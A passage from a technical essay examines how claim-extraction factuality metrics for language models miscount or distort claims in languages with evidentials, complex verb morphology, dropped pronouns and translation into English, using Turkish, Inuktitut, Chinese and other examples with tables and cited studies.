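| Count content and source separately | Both of the claims above | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The same text can score from 0.80 to 1.00, but these scores don't show whether a rule rewards good marking, because a model might mark the wrong sentences. The next table uses the same ten statements, eight of them true, and varies only which ones the model presents as hearsay. It assumes that a report exists for every statement marked this way.

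| Statements marked as hearsay | Bare content | Report only | Drop | Count both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Four, including both false ones | 8/10 | 10/10 | 6/6 | 12/14 |
| Four, all of them true | 8/10 | 8/10 | 4/6 | 12/14 |
| All ten | 8/10 | 10/10 | no claims | 18/20 |

Keeping only the bare content discards the marking, so a model that passes on a rumour as a rumour gets the same score as one that states it as fact. For the Quechua speaker who denied getting any money, this rule produces two contradictory claims, that people left her a lot and that they left her nothing. At least one must be false, so she scores at most 0.50 even if she is sincere and accurate.

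If we check only whether someone made the report, the careful model in the second row gets a perfect score, but so does a model that marks every claim as reported. The check is also very easy to pass because Quechua *-si* doesn't identify who made the report, so any source will do. The more widely a false rumour has spread, the easier it is to confirm that someone has reported it. For a language model, the claim that someone reported it is close to trivial, because nearly everything the model can write about Collins comes from what other people wrote.

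Dropping reported sentences is the only rule of the four that separates all the cases, with scores of 1.00 for good marking, 0.80 for none and 0.67 for bad marking. But it also removes content. Under F1@K with $K = 10$, the careful model scores 0.75 because it has only six supported claims left, while a model that marks nothing scores 0.80. A study that uses F1@K would therefore give careful marking a lower score than no marking, even though careful marking improves precision.

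Counting both claims looks like a fair compromise, but the score is 12/14 whether the model marks the false statements or four true ones. The source claims are all true, so they raise the score regardless of where they appear. If $P$ is the precision of the content and $m$ is the number of source claims per content claim, the score is

$$P' = \frac{P + m}{1 + m}$$

With $P = 0.80$ and $m = 0.4$, this gives 0.86, and marking all ten statements raises it to 0.90.

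It would be better to report two precision scores, one for plain statements and one for the content of reported ones. The careful model would score 6/6 and 2/4, which would show that it uses hearsay marking where its content is less reliable. The model that marks four true statements as hearsay would score 4/6 and 4/4, which would show that its plain statements are the less reliable ones.

### Losing the marker during extraction

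The published extraction methods don't clearly adopt any of these rules for a language like Turkish. VeriScore keeps only the modifiers that identify an event, and the writer's source isn't one of them, so it would probably keep only the bare content. Claimify discards speculation, so an extractor that treated -mIş as a sign of guessing might drop the sentence. BenchIE treats a statement and its attribution as one fact, which amounts to accepting the claim in either form.

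Losing a hedge causes different problems in English and Turkish. If an English extractor deletes "reportedly", the remaining sentence doesn't indicate its source. A Turkish extractor that writes its claims in the past tense has to choose an ending. If it changes *olmuş* to *oldu*, it replaces the form for events the writer did not witness with the form for witnessed events. The new sentence is grammatical, so someone checking the claim list for fluency wouldn't notice. The change is less serious if -DI, the ending in *oldu*, is simply a past tense with no evidential meaning, as some linguists argue. An extractor that translates its claims from Turkish into English can lose the marker even more easily.

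Pairs of Turkish sentences that differ only in the verb ending would directly test how often this happens. If an extractor consistently produced more claims from *olmuş* than from *oldu*, or hedged one and not the other, the ending would be the cause. The test should also include a third form, *olmuştur*, because it is very common in the kind of text that factuality tests use.

### Turkish encyclopedias and newspapers

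*Olmuştur* combines -mIş with the ending -DIR. Grammars associate -DIR with assumptions and general truths, but in formal writing the combination is an ordinary way to state a fact. Simeonova and Arslan counted verb forms in several kinds of Turkish text. Their encyclopedic sample is made up of the Wikipedia articles on the Nika riots and Halley's Comet and a passage on the Renaissance from a school textbook. The table gives the number of verbs with each ending in three of the samples.

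| Ending | Example | Encyclopedia and textbook | News | Folktales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -mIş and -DIR | *olmuştur*, "became" | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| -DI | *oldu*, "became" | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| -DIR alone | *astronottur*, "is an astronaut" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| -mIş alone | *olmuş*, "became, apparently" | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | | 35 | 25 | 30 |

The hearsay form is almost absent from the encyclopedic texts, although the writers can have witnessed very little of what they describe, which includes the Nika riots of 532. Nearly a third of the verbs in these texts have -DI, the "witnessed" ending, as does every verb in the news sample. In these genres, an extractor that turned -DI into a claim that the writer saw the event would add a claim the text does not make. The choice of ending mainly reflects the type of text and gives little information about the source of a particular fact.

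The samples are very small. The news sample comes from two articles in one magazine, one of them a New York Times report, presumably translated from English. The contrast between folktales and news is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the exact shares in encyclopedic prose could easily differ in other articles.

If a model's Turkish biographies follow the same conventions, true hearsay marking will hardly affect their scores. With two source claims for every 35 content claims, counting the source claims too raises precision only from 0.80 to 0.81. Misreading the endings would distort the scores more. An extractor that treated every -mIş as hearsay would also count the 17 verbs with -DIR, raising the score to 0.87. If the rule is to drop reported sentences, the same mistake would remove 54% of the statements instead of 6%. The mistake is plausible because -mIş has other uses. In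 *seçilememişti*, "he had not managed to get selected", it marks completion rather than hearsay.

Bulgarian, by comparison, has separate direct, indirect and reportative forms but distributes them differently. In Simeonova and Arslan's Bulgarian news sample, 11 of 38 verbs were reportative, 12 were indirect and none were direct. The other 15 were in the historical present, which has no evidential marking and was the only form used in the encyclopedic sample. Simeonova and Arslan suggest that the Turkish indirect form may imply uncertainty more strongly, and that Turkish journalists therefore avoid it to sound authoritative.

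Suppose a model follows these conventions and writes news summaries with a precision of 0.80 in both languages. If the extractor counts content and source as separate claims, the Turkish score stays at 0.80. The Bulgarian score rises to 0.84 if only the reportative produces a source claim, and to 0.88 if the indirect form does too. Dropping reported sentences would leave the Turkish claim list unchanged and shorten the Bulgarian one by 29% to 61%.

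Comparisons of how often models hedge in different languages face the same difficulty. A count of reportative forms would make Bulgarian news look heavily hedged and Turkish news unhedged, even if the writers were equally sure of their facts. A fair comparison would need to measure each count against the norm for that genre in that language, and include optional words such as "reportedly", which Turkish and Bulgarian writers can also use.

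### Trustworthy and untrustworthy sources

Outside these fixed genres, the Turkish endings carry some information about confidence. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences that named an outside source. The source was either trustworthy, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...", or less trustworthy, as in "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Each person completed 20 sentences of each type and 20 unrelated ones.

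| Source | -DI | -mIş | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Less trustworthy | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

All the information was second-hand, so -DI should have been rare in both rows if the endings marked only whether the speaker had witnessed the event. Instead, it was the more common ending in both. Excluding other answers, its share was 67.7% with trustworthy sources and 51.8% with the rest. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the choice depends on the quality of the source as well as its type. They don't claim to settle whether -DI is a true evidential or just a past tense.

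The effect is reliable but modest. Suppose a reader sees only the ending and knows that the two types of source are equally likely. From these shares, -mIş would raise the probability of a less trustworthy source from 50% to 60%, and -DI would lower it to 43%. An extractor that discards the ending therefore loses some information about the writer's confidence, but one that translates every -mIş as "probably not true" would badly overstate the writer's doubt. In these sentences, the words "according to the lady next door" are much stronger evidence about the source than the ending is.

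Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences to ten language models, most of them small. The models ranged from a Turkish GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B and included a 20-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Turkish astrology. They either filled the gap freely, filled it after being told to use the past tense, or chose between a -DI form and a -mIş form. The table shows, for the people and for five of the models, how many percentage points higher the share of -DI was when the source was trustworthy. A negative number means the model did the opposite of what people did.

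| | Free gap | Past tense required | Choice of two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +15.9 | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish version | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B, astrology version | −20.4 | −9.7 | +10.9 |

Only Gemma 3 shifted by a similar amount in the same direction under all three prompts. Many of the other results are based on few usable answers. In the free task, even Gemma 3 produced one of the two endings only 64.5% of the time, and one model never did. When the models chose between two forms, the differences were mostly in the same direction as in humans, but none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

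Gemma 3 differed from people more in its default preference for -DI than in its sensitivity to how trustworthy the source was. In the free task with less trustworthy sources, it used -DI in 88.9% of its usable answers, compared with 51.8% for people. A model with such a strong default will rarely mark hearsay, so a plain -DI in its output is weak evidence of how confident it is.

Some of the apparent preferences may come from the format of the task. WiroAI, an 8-billion-parameter Turkish model, used -DI in over 90% of its usable free answers but chose it at most 15% of the time when offered two options. The -DI form was always option A, so a model's bias toward one letter could look like a preference for an ending.

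None of the ten models is a current frontier model, and larger ones may follow Turkish usage more closely. The experiment also tested single missing words in sentences that already name their source. In a long answer, the model has to select which facts to present as hearsay. To credit it for doing so, a scorer first has to measure how often that model uses -mIş when it is fully confident.

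## Word-building and clause structure

Besides the evidential, a Turkish verb can carry endings for causation, the passive, ability and negation, which English normally expresses with separate words. One Turkish verb can therefore match a whole English clause, so its claims seem easy to under-count. The number of endings is still a poor guide to the number of claims, because some endings add information that can stand alone, while others change the meaning of everything else in the sentence.

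### A verb with six parts

NASA planned to launch Gemini 6 in October 1965 but postponed the flight after losing the unmanned target for its docking test. Gemini 6 flew in December instead. In Turkish, *Gemini 6 Ekim 1965'te uçurulamadı* means "Gemini 6 could not be flown in October 1965". The sentence is invented, but the verb is an ordinary one with six parts:

| *uç* | *-ur* | *-ul* | *-a* | *-ma* | *-dı* |
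|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fly | cause to | passive | be able to | not | past |

An extractor that writes one claim per verb finds one claim here and one in the English translation, if it treats "could be flown" as a single verb. A freer translation, "NASA was unable to get Gemini 6 to fly in October 1965", has three verbs, so the English count depends on the translator's wording as well as the language.

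The alternative is one claim per property or relation, as in the Russellian examples that Wanner and colleagues wrote. This works well for the positive sentence *Gemini 6 Aralık 1965'te uçuruldu*, "Gemini 6 was flown in December 1965". It says that there was a flight $e$, that the craft was Gemini 6, that someone $x$ flew it, and that this happened in December 1965:

$$\exists e\,\exists x\,[\text{flight}(e) \wedge \text{craft}(e, \text{Gemini 6}) \wedge \text{by}(e,x) \wedge \text{in}(e, \text{December 1965})]$$

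Each of the four parts follows from the whole, so the sentence yields four claims. In the negative sentence, the endings for "not" ($\neg$) and "able" ($\Diamond$, "it was possible that") apply to all the parts together:

$$\neg\Diamond\,\exists e\,\exists x\,[\text{flight}(e) \wedge \text{craft}(e, \text{Gemini 6}) \wedge \text{by}(e,x) \wedge \text{in}(e, \text{October 1965})]$$

This rules out a Gemini 6 flight in October 1965, but not other flights that month or a Gemini 6 flight at another time. "Nothing flew in October 1965" is false, because the Soviet Union launched a Moon probe that month. "Gemini 6 did not fly" is also false, because it flew in December. If an extractor produced only these two claims, the true sentence would score 0. The sentence does support the claims that Gemini 6 could not be flown in October 1965 and that it therefore did not fly then.

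The six-part verb therefore yields one or two claims, and the four-part *uçuruldu* yields four. Their English translations yield the same numbers. The languages differ in how easily an extractor could miss the negation, which in Turkish is the single syllable *-ma* in the middle of a word.

Verbs this long are also uncommon in Turkish. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) used automatic tools to analyse a large set of Turkish test sentences and found an average of 2.25 morphemes (meaningful parts) per word. Only about one word in twenty had more than five. Long verbs are much more common in some other languages. In the spoken data of *A Resource for Computational Experiments on Mapudungun* (2019), a typical complex verb in Mapudungun, a language of Chile and Argentina, has five or six morphemes.

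### Nouns inside verbs

Polysynthetic languages can also put a noun inside the verb, which linguists call noun incorporation. Elsner and Needle (2023), in *Translating a low-resource language using GPT-3 and a human-readable dictionary*, give the Inuktitut word *saviggirunnaqtutit*, which they translate as "You can bring your knife":

| *savik* | *-ggiq* | *-runnaq* | *-tutit* |
|---|---|---|---|
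| snow knife | bring | be able to | you |

Under the verb rule, the word and its translation yield one claim each. Under the property-and-relation rule, the Inuktitut yields three, that someone can bring something, that this person is "you", and that the thing is a snow knife. (Ability doesn't block the split when there is no negation, because if a combination is possible, so is each of its parts.) The English yields four because it adds that the knife is yours, though none of the four parts of the Inuktitut word means "your". The translation also leaves out that the knife is a snow knife.

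A noun can appear both inside the verb and beside it. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) describes an example from Arapaho, an Algonquian language of the Great Plains. The sentence has the separate noun *woxhooxebii*, "horses", even though the verb already includes horses. The separate noun is optional and adds emphasis, as in "horses, not buffalos". An extractor that looked for participants only outside the verb would find the horses when the separate noun is present and miss them when it is left out.

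Affixes on a verb can also mark the participants in an event. Verbs in some languages agree with up to four participants, according to *UniMorph 4.0*, a database of word forms in 182 languages (Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues, 2022). In the Georgian verb *gagishvebt*, "we will let you go", the affixes mark both "we" and "you".

The verb itself is not a constant unit either. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2018), in *Lost in Translation*, give the sentence "I have two brothers" in three related languages of Mexico:

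| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Root of the predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahuatl | *kate ome nokniwan* | are two my-brothers | be |
| Wixarika | *yuhutame nep+we'iwa* | two I-them-brother | brother |
| Yorem Nokki | *woori sailamne hipure* | two brothers-I have | have |

In Wixarika, the word for "brother" takes the subject and object markers that a verb would take. An extractor that counted only facts with a verbal root, like "have" or "be", would find one claim in Nahuatl, one in Yorem Nokki and none in Wixarika. The property-and-relation rule gives two claims in all three languages, that the speaker has brothers and that there are two of them. This rule is more consistent here, but it depends on an extractor that can parse the sentences.

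### Details that English requires

A claim count can also be wrong because the extractor adds information that the original text leaves open. English nouns are singular or plural, English verbs usually show tense, and a singular noun such as "astronaut" normally needs "a" or "the". Chinese can express all of this with numerals, time words and other markers, but a writer may leave it out. *Kēlínsī yǒu nǚ'ér*, word for word "Collins have daughter", doesn't specify how many daughters he had or whether he is alive. An extractor that writes its claims in English has to choose singular or plural, and a tense.

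| English claim | What it suggests beyond the Chinese | Match with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Collins has a daughter. | One daughter, still alive | Neither is right |
| Collins has daughters. | Several daughters, still alive | Number right |
| Collins had a daughter. | One daughter, in the past | Tense right |
| Collins had daughters. | Several daughters, in the past | Both right |

Collins died in 2021 and had two daughters. The Chinese sentence is true, but a strict verifier would accept only the last English claim. A lenient one would also accept the third, since a man with two daughters has a daughter.

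Definiteness can matter more. The Mandarin sentence *Kēlínsī shì Āpōluó 11 hào de yǔhángyuán*, word for word "Collins be Apollo 11's astronaut", is true. In English, "Collins was an astronaut on Apollo 11" is also true, but "Collins was the astronaut on Apollo 11" is false because there were three. A good model would choose the right article for Collins, but it may have to guess for an obscure person.

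The same problem can arise when an extractor splits off a number. Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) point out in *TatBLiMP*, a grammar test for the Turkic language Tatar, that a noun stays singular after a numeral, so "five books" is *biş kitap*, "five book". Removing "five" to make a separate claim leaves "book", which an English extractor could mistake for a single book.

With pronouns, the extra detail is gender. Turkish *o* means "he", "she" or "it", so *O 1966'da uzaya çıktı* means that someone of unspecified sex went into space in 1966. The English claim needs "he" or "she", and a wrong choice could lead a verifier to reject the claim or look for a different person. Replacing the pronoun with a name, as VeriScore's prompt requires, avoids the problem here, but not in "Collins made his first flight in 1966", where "his" remains.

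Like wrongly restored subjects, these additions lower precision more than they change the number of claims.

Other languages are sometimes more specific than English. Mager and colleagues took 594 equivalent sentences in each of their three languages and used statistical translation models to try to match each morpheme with a Spanish one. The Wixarika morphemes that most often had no match included *p+*, which marks a statement as an assertion, and others for shape and movement. Another Wixarika morpheme, *u*, places the action within the speaker's sight. Mager and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is approximate. Still, a translator who drops *u* removes information that a Wixarika speaker could have checked, and a translator working into Wixarika has to guess whether the speaker could see the action.

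### Clause chains and long sentences

In the Turkish sentence *Collins 1966'da uzaya çıkıp 1969'da Ay'a uçtu*, only the last verb has an ending for tense. Word for word, it is "Collins 1966-in to-space going-out 1969-in to-Moon flew", and it means "Collins went into space in 1966 and flew to the Moon in 1969". The ending *-ıp* on the first verb shows that it has the same tense and subject as the last one. Linguists call such a sequence a clause chain, and some languages have much longer ones.

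A rule of one claim per tensed verb finds one claim in the Turkish and two in the English. The Turkish count is too low, because the content divides cleanly into two events. An extractor can't rely on linking words to find the boundary either. Saetov and Gaynullin explain that Tatar forms many subordinate clauses by adding endings that turn the verb into a noun or participle, where English would use "that" or "who".

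Chinese writers can produce a similar effect with punctuation, using commas to join several clauses that an English writer would put in separate sentences. Most extractors handle one sentence per call, so they may receive far more content per call in Chinese than in English.

Long sentences cause omissions even in English. Wanner and colleagues tested their extraction methods on a sentence about the death of Alfred Hitchcock, who left films that "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers". The two verbs and two objects combine into four claims, but no method produced all four. None produced the simple claim that Hitchcock died, either; each attached the date or the place.

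A limit on the extractor's output length can also cut a list of claims short, but a high limit does this only for very long sentences. Wanner and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, enough for 34 claims of 15 tokens each.

Claimify's practice of discarding any sentence with an unresolved ambiguity is a bigger problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a clause has such an ambiguity and $k$ the number of clauses in a sentence. If the clauses are independent, the expected share of the content that survives is

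$$(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$, that is 95% for one-clause sentences, 81% for four clauses and 66% for eight. Two equally clear texts could therefore lose very different amounts of content because of their punctuation. Longer sentences do have one advantage with VeriScore. Its extractor receives up to three preceding sentences, which contain more context when they are longer.

Splitting the text into clauses before extraction would even out the amount of content per call. But finding the clauses requires grammatical analysis, and some methods derive the claims themselves from such analysis.

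### Counting from a grammatical analysis

PredPatt, the rule-based method that Wanner and colleagues tested, starts from a Universal Dependencies analysis, which labels grammatical relations the same way across languages. A program called a parser first links each word to the word it depends on, for example a subject to its verb. PredPatt then finds the predicates, such as "joined", and the arguments of each one, such as "Collins" and "the third group".

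Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) moves further from the wording, representing a text as a graph whose nodes are events and things and whose links are the relations between them. Each event has an aspect label, which separates states and habits from completed actions. Another label records whether the writer, or someone the writer cites, affirms or denies the event, and whether that commitment is full, partial or neutral. UMR is designed for languages as different as English and Arapaho, and annotators can choose a broader label if a language leaves a distinction open.

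The table gives the counts these schemes should produce for the examples above if every analysis is correct. These counts are derived from the design of the schemes, not from running them.

| Sentence | PredPatt predicates | UMR events | UMR links to participants, places, times and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Gemini 6 in October | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| English translation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inuktitut, bringing a knife | 1 | 1 | 2 |
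| English translation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Turkish, Collins in 1966 and 1969 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| English translation | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the English knife sentence, PredPatt extracts the possession in "your knife" as a second predicate only if the user turns that option on. In the Inuktitut sentence, it would return the whole word as a predicate without arguments. Universal Dependencies normally links whole words and records their endings as labels, so the knife has no node of its own.

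UMR gives the same number of events in each pair. Its commitment labels could prevent the errors with *uçurulamadı* by marking the October flight as something the writer fully denies. An extractor could then keep the event whole instead of splitting it into false claims. Bringing the knife would be labeled as possible, not as something that happened.

All of this depends on the parser. Turkish has several, and *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* used one from the spaCy software library. Its steps depend on one another, so an error in analysing a word's endings can affect the analysis of the sentence. Inuktitut words must be split into morphemes before parsing. Stenlund, Myneni and Riedel fine-tuned language models for this step in *Surface-Level Morphological Segmentation of Low-resource Inuktitut Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Universal Dependencies can link the parts of words,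 as its collection for the related language St. Lawrence Island Yupik does, but someone has to do that work for each language. UMR has much less annotated text than Universal Dependencies for training a parser.

Even when the analysis is correct, PredPatt outputs fragments such as "born 1908 community leader" rather than sentences a verifier can check. Wanner and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each fragment as a sentence. One example in their prompt turns this fragment into "The community leader was born in 1908", which adds "the", "was" and "in". They also told the model to resolve tense. If the fragments came from Chinese, the model would again have to supply details that the source left open.

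Rewriting can also introduce serious errors. The PredPatt method produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash earning "his bachelor's and master's degrees". People can inspect the rules that divide the text, but a language model still writes the claims that the verifier checks.

Checking the analysis by hand requires knowing both the language and the labels. Batsuren and colleagues illustrate their scheme with the Turkish word *kedisini*, which means "his cat" or "her cat" as a direct object, but they print the label for "my cat". Someone who knew only Turkish or only the labels wouldn't notice the mistake.

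### Tests of models on complex words

Most current extractors are language models that read the sentence directly, so their counts depend on how well they understand complex words. *PACUTE* (Montalan, Africa and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Filipino, which can insert an affix into the middle of a root, as when *kain* ("eat") becomes *kumain* ("ate"). When models had to identify the affix or the root in such words, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 90.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 76.2%. Accuracy was lower on a set of tasks that ranged from recognising letters to taking words apart, changing the pieces and reassembling them. GPT-5.5 reached 77.5%, Claude 68.0% and Gemini 62.2%.

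Claim extraction depends more on recognising affixes than on producing them, since an extractor can usually express an affix's meaning in a separate word. Even at producing a form from a root and an affix, native speakers scored only slightly higher than Gemini, 91.1% to 90.0%. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

Older models did much worse on Turkish and Finnish. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a root and a shuffled list of endings and asked for the finished word. In Turkish, GPT-4 scored 43 percentage points below native speakers when the roots were real and 51 points below when they were invented. Its accuracy fell almost to zero as the number of endings rose to seven, while people did about equally well regardless of the number.

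With real roots, only 31% of GPT-4's wrong answers were ungrammatical, but 67% contained morphemes that weren't in the prompt. It often produced a common word in place of the one requested. If an extractor did the same when restating a rare Turkish verb, it would write a fluent claim with a different meaning. However, Ismayilzada and colleagues tested whether models could build and judge words, not whether they understood them.

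Tests of grammatical judgement are a weak guide to how well a model extracts claims, for the same reason. Saetov and Gaynullin's test has 1,248 pairs of Tatar sentences, one correct and one with a single error, and a model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Gemma 4 31B passed 92% of the pairs and Qwen3-32B passed 81%. A model with only 125 million parameters, trained on Tatar alone, passed 97%, though a model that small would probably extract claims poorly. On pairs that depended on whether a question word was inside or outside a subordinate clause, Qwen3 scored 51%, about the same as guessing, so it may also have trouble finding clause boundaries.

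Tests on whole texts better reflect what a claim extractor does. *Beyond Word Boundaries (2026)* tested prompted language models on grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. They beat specially trained systems by 7 points in English but trailed them by 5 in Hebrew, where a single written word can contain a preposition, an article and a noun. Giving the language models the correct divisions within words did not consistently help, so splitting words was not their only difficulty.

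Inuktitut remains the hardest case with published figures. *Machine Translation (Inuktitut to English) on NH News Articles Children Books Average*, a set of results collected by the benchmark site Wizwand, uses BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one. GPT-5 scored at most 14.8, against 32.8 for a dedicated system. A gap this large suggests that GPT-5 misread many of the sentences, although BLEU doesn't count errors of meaning. However it split those sentences into claims, the claims would be unreliable.

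The amount of training text may explain more of these differences than grammar does. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reached that conclusion from a test with invented words in four European languages. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) describes the wider findings as mixed and cites studies that attribute the differences to scarce data and to the way models divide words into tokens. Ismayilzada and colleagues found little sign that tokenization was a cause, because GPT-4 did no better when they gave it word pieces that matched its own tokens. If training data is the main cause, extraction should improve faster in Turkish than in Inuktitut, because far more Turkish text exists.

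### Misunderstanding or a different way of splitting

A low count can mean that an extractor missed something or that it put more into each claim. Two checks distinguish these cases. Let $S$ be the original sentence and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the extracted claims, and let $\models$ mean "implies". The list is faithful if the sentence implies every claim, and complete if the claims together imply the sentence:

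$$S \models a_i \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\qquad a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge a_n \models S$$

Two claim lists that pass both checks contain the same information, so any difference in length comes from how finely they divide it. The filter that Wanner and colleagues recommend applies only the first check, so it would not catch an omission. The table shows the results of both checks on possible claim lists for *Gemini 6 Ekim 1965'te uçurulamadı*.

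| Extracted claims | Faithful | Complete | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6 could not be flown in October 1965. | yes | yes | One claim, correct |
| The same claim, and: Gemini 6 did not fly in October 1965. | yes | yes | Finer splitting |
| Gemini 6 did not fly in October 1965. | yes | no | Lost *-a*, "be able to" |
| Gemini 6 could be flown in October 1965. | no | no | Lost *-ma*, "not" |

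Splitting by property and relation can also fail the completeness check. "Gemini 6 flew" and "something flew in December 1965" don't together imply that Gemini 6 flew in December 1965, because they could describe different flights. The claims have to specify that they describe the same flight, which makes them longer and less independent.

A model that overlooks *-ma* when extracting claims may overlook it again when judging what implies what, so for languages that models read poorly, the judges need to be fluent speakers. They could also ask the extractor, in Turkish, whether Gemini 6 flew in October 1965. If it correctly answers no but leaves the fact out of its claims, the fault is probably in how it splits the text into claims. If it answers yes, it has misread the verb, and changing the extraction rules is unlikely to help.

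## Translating into English or extracting claims directly in English

To avoid splitting Turkish or Korean sentences, evaluators often translate the answer first or have the extractor write its claims in English. A model still has to understand the original sentence either way. But every claim ends up in English, the language researchers designed the splitting methods for, so one English verifier can check them all.

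### A round trip from English

The main evidence for translating first comes from *Multi-FAct*, which tested the approach on English biographies that human annotators had already fact-checked for the original FActScore study. GPT-4 translated the biographies into eight languages, GPT-3.5 translated them back, and the researchers scored the result. In the table, a positive error means the automatic score was lower than the human score.

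| Language | Correlation with human scores | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| English, untranslated | 0.84 | −1.4 |
| German | 0.83 | −0.7 |
| French | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −1.4 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −1.5 |
| Korean | 0.80 | +0.9 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | +2.1 |
| Bengali | 0.84 | +2.7 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | +4.0 |

Two translations in a row, by models from early 2024, hardly weakened the link between the scores and human judgement, but they changed the average scores more. The Chinese round trip lowered the score by 5.4 points compared with the untranslated text, though the content should have been the same. The English result matches a test on 44 biographies. If the other languages used the same 44, each mean error has a standard error of about 2 points, so the Chinese error is barely distinguishable from chance. The four languages with positive errors also score lowest in the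 study's ranking, so translation may explain part of their deficit.

The check supports translation as a tool, but it barely tests the effects of grammar, because text that began in English keeps much of its English structure. "In 1963 Collins became an astronaut" has a subject, and a translator will normally keep the name. The sentence also states this directly, so its Turkish version would end in *oldu* or *olmuştur*, with no hearsay marker that could be lost in translation back to English. A biography that a model composes in Turkish or Chinese may leave far more unstated. The researchers also compared only scores, which can stay the same even when the number of claims changes.

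### Google Translate and the missing pronoun

*Multi-FAct* used GPT-3.5 to translate because Google Translate didn't keep a person's gender consistent throughout a text. The researchers still ran the round trip with both systems. The last column shows how much lower the score was with Google Translate.

| Language | Error with GPT-3.5 | Error with Google Translate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
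| French | −1.3 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| German | −1.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | +2.8 | +5.1 | 2.3 |
| Swahili | −1.6 | +1.7 | 3.3 |
| Bengali | +2.2 | +5.7 | 3.5 |
| Korean | +0.6 | +4.5 | 3.9 |
| Chinese | +2.9 | +8.8 | 5.9 |
| Spanish | −1.2 | +5.8 | 7.0 |

French and German, the only two of the eight languages that normally require a subject pronoun, changed least. Spanish changed most, although it resembles English far more than Korean or Swahili does and has plentiful training data. Guessing missing pronouns during translation would produce this pattern. The Spanish sentence *Nació en 1930* means "was born in 1930", so a system that translates it in isolation has to guess between "he" and "she". If it guesses wrong, a verifier may reject a claim that was true in Spanish.

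The pattern is only suggestive. French and German would take the two lowest places one time in 28 if the order of the eight languages were random, and the researchers didn't set out to test this explanation. Repeated runs with GPT-3.5 also differed by about a point. Wrong pronouns could explain the whole Spanish difference only if they made the verifier reject about one in nine of the claims it would otherwise have accepted.

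### What English adds and removes

The pronoun problem also appears in text translated into English. Vu and colleagues give a Spanish claim, evidently about Pope Francis, that begins *Ingresó al seminario* ("entered the seminary"). The English version reads "He entered the Villa Devoto seminar". "He" is a correct guess, but "seminar" is a mistranslation that could lead a strict verifier to reject a true claim.

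English also requires a choice of number, tense and article where Chinese may leave them open, as in the sentence about Collins's daughters. With Turkish, the evidential is a further problem. For example, *O yıl uzaya çıkmış* means that one person of unspecified sex went into space that year, and that the writer heard or inferred this.

| English translation | What it adds | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
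| He went into space that year. | The person was a man | The indirect evidence |
| She reportedly went into space that year. | The person was a woman, and the evidence was a report | Nothing |
| They apparently went into space that year. | Nothing | The fact that it was one person |
| Collins apparently went into space that year. | Nothing, if the text is about Collins | Nothing |

Only the last translation keeps the meaning intact, and the translator needs the surrounding text to produce it. The first translation drops the hearsay marker before the sentence reaches the extractor, so even an extractor with a careful rule for reported claims can extract only the bare content. A translator can also make the opposite mistake and add "reportedly" to a plain statement of fact, by reading the *-mış* in a formal *çıkmıştır* as hearsay.

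*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages and a training corpus designed around grammatical features. Linguists wrote 606 paragraphs, each built to include several features from a list of 61. The list includes dropped subjects and evidentials for direct, reported and inferred information. The linguists also added notes on context, such as a person's gender, because some target languages require details that the paragraph doesn't give.

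Every paragraph not written in English was translated into English before going into more than 100 less widely written languages. The translators therefore had to supply evidentials from cues in the English or in a translation of it. Claim checking needs the reverse skill of noticing a short evidential ending and expressing it in English. Researchers could use the corpus to test this by having a system translate the finished versions back into English and asking speakers which evidentials the English preserved. Each feature the linguists kept appears at least 38 times, enough to detect a large loss.

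The context notes suggest an easy improvement for factuality tests. An evaluator knows whom the model was writing about and can give the translator that person's name and gender, though this helps less in passages about several people. In the Chinese test of zero pronouns, no model translated more than 44% of the omitted pronouns correctly from plain text.

### Translation mainly helps the verifier

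Vu and colleagues also tested translation on the Spanish, Arabic and Bengali biographies written by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 first split the text into claims in the original language. Google Translate then translated the claims and the Wikipedia pages into English, and four models judged both versions. Since translation came after splitting, the number of claims didn't change, and any difference in results comes from the later steps.

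The table shows how often each verifier agreed with native speakers who could search the whole internet. Each figure averages the results for the two models' texts.

| Verifier | Spanish, original → English | Arabic, original → English | Bengali, original → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% → 89% | 90% → 88% | 88% → 85% |
| Gemini Pro | 74% → 71% | 78% → 76% | 58% → 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% → 87% | 84% → 87% | 68% → 81% |
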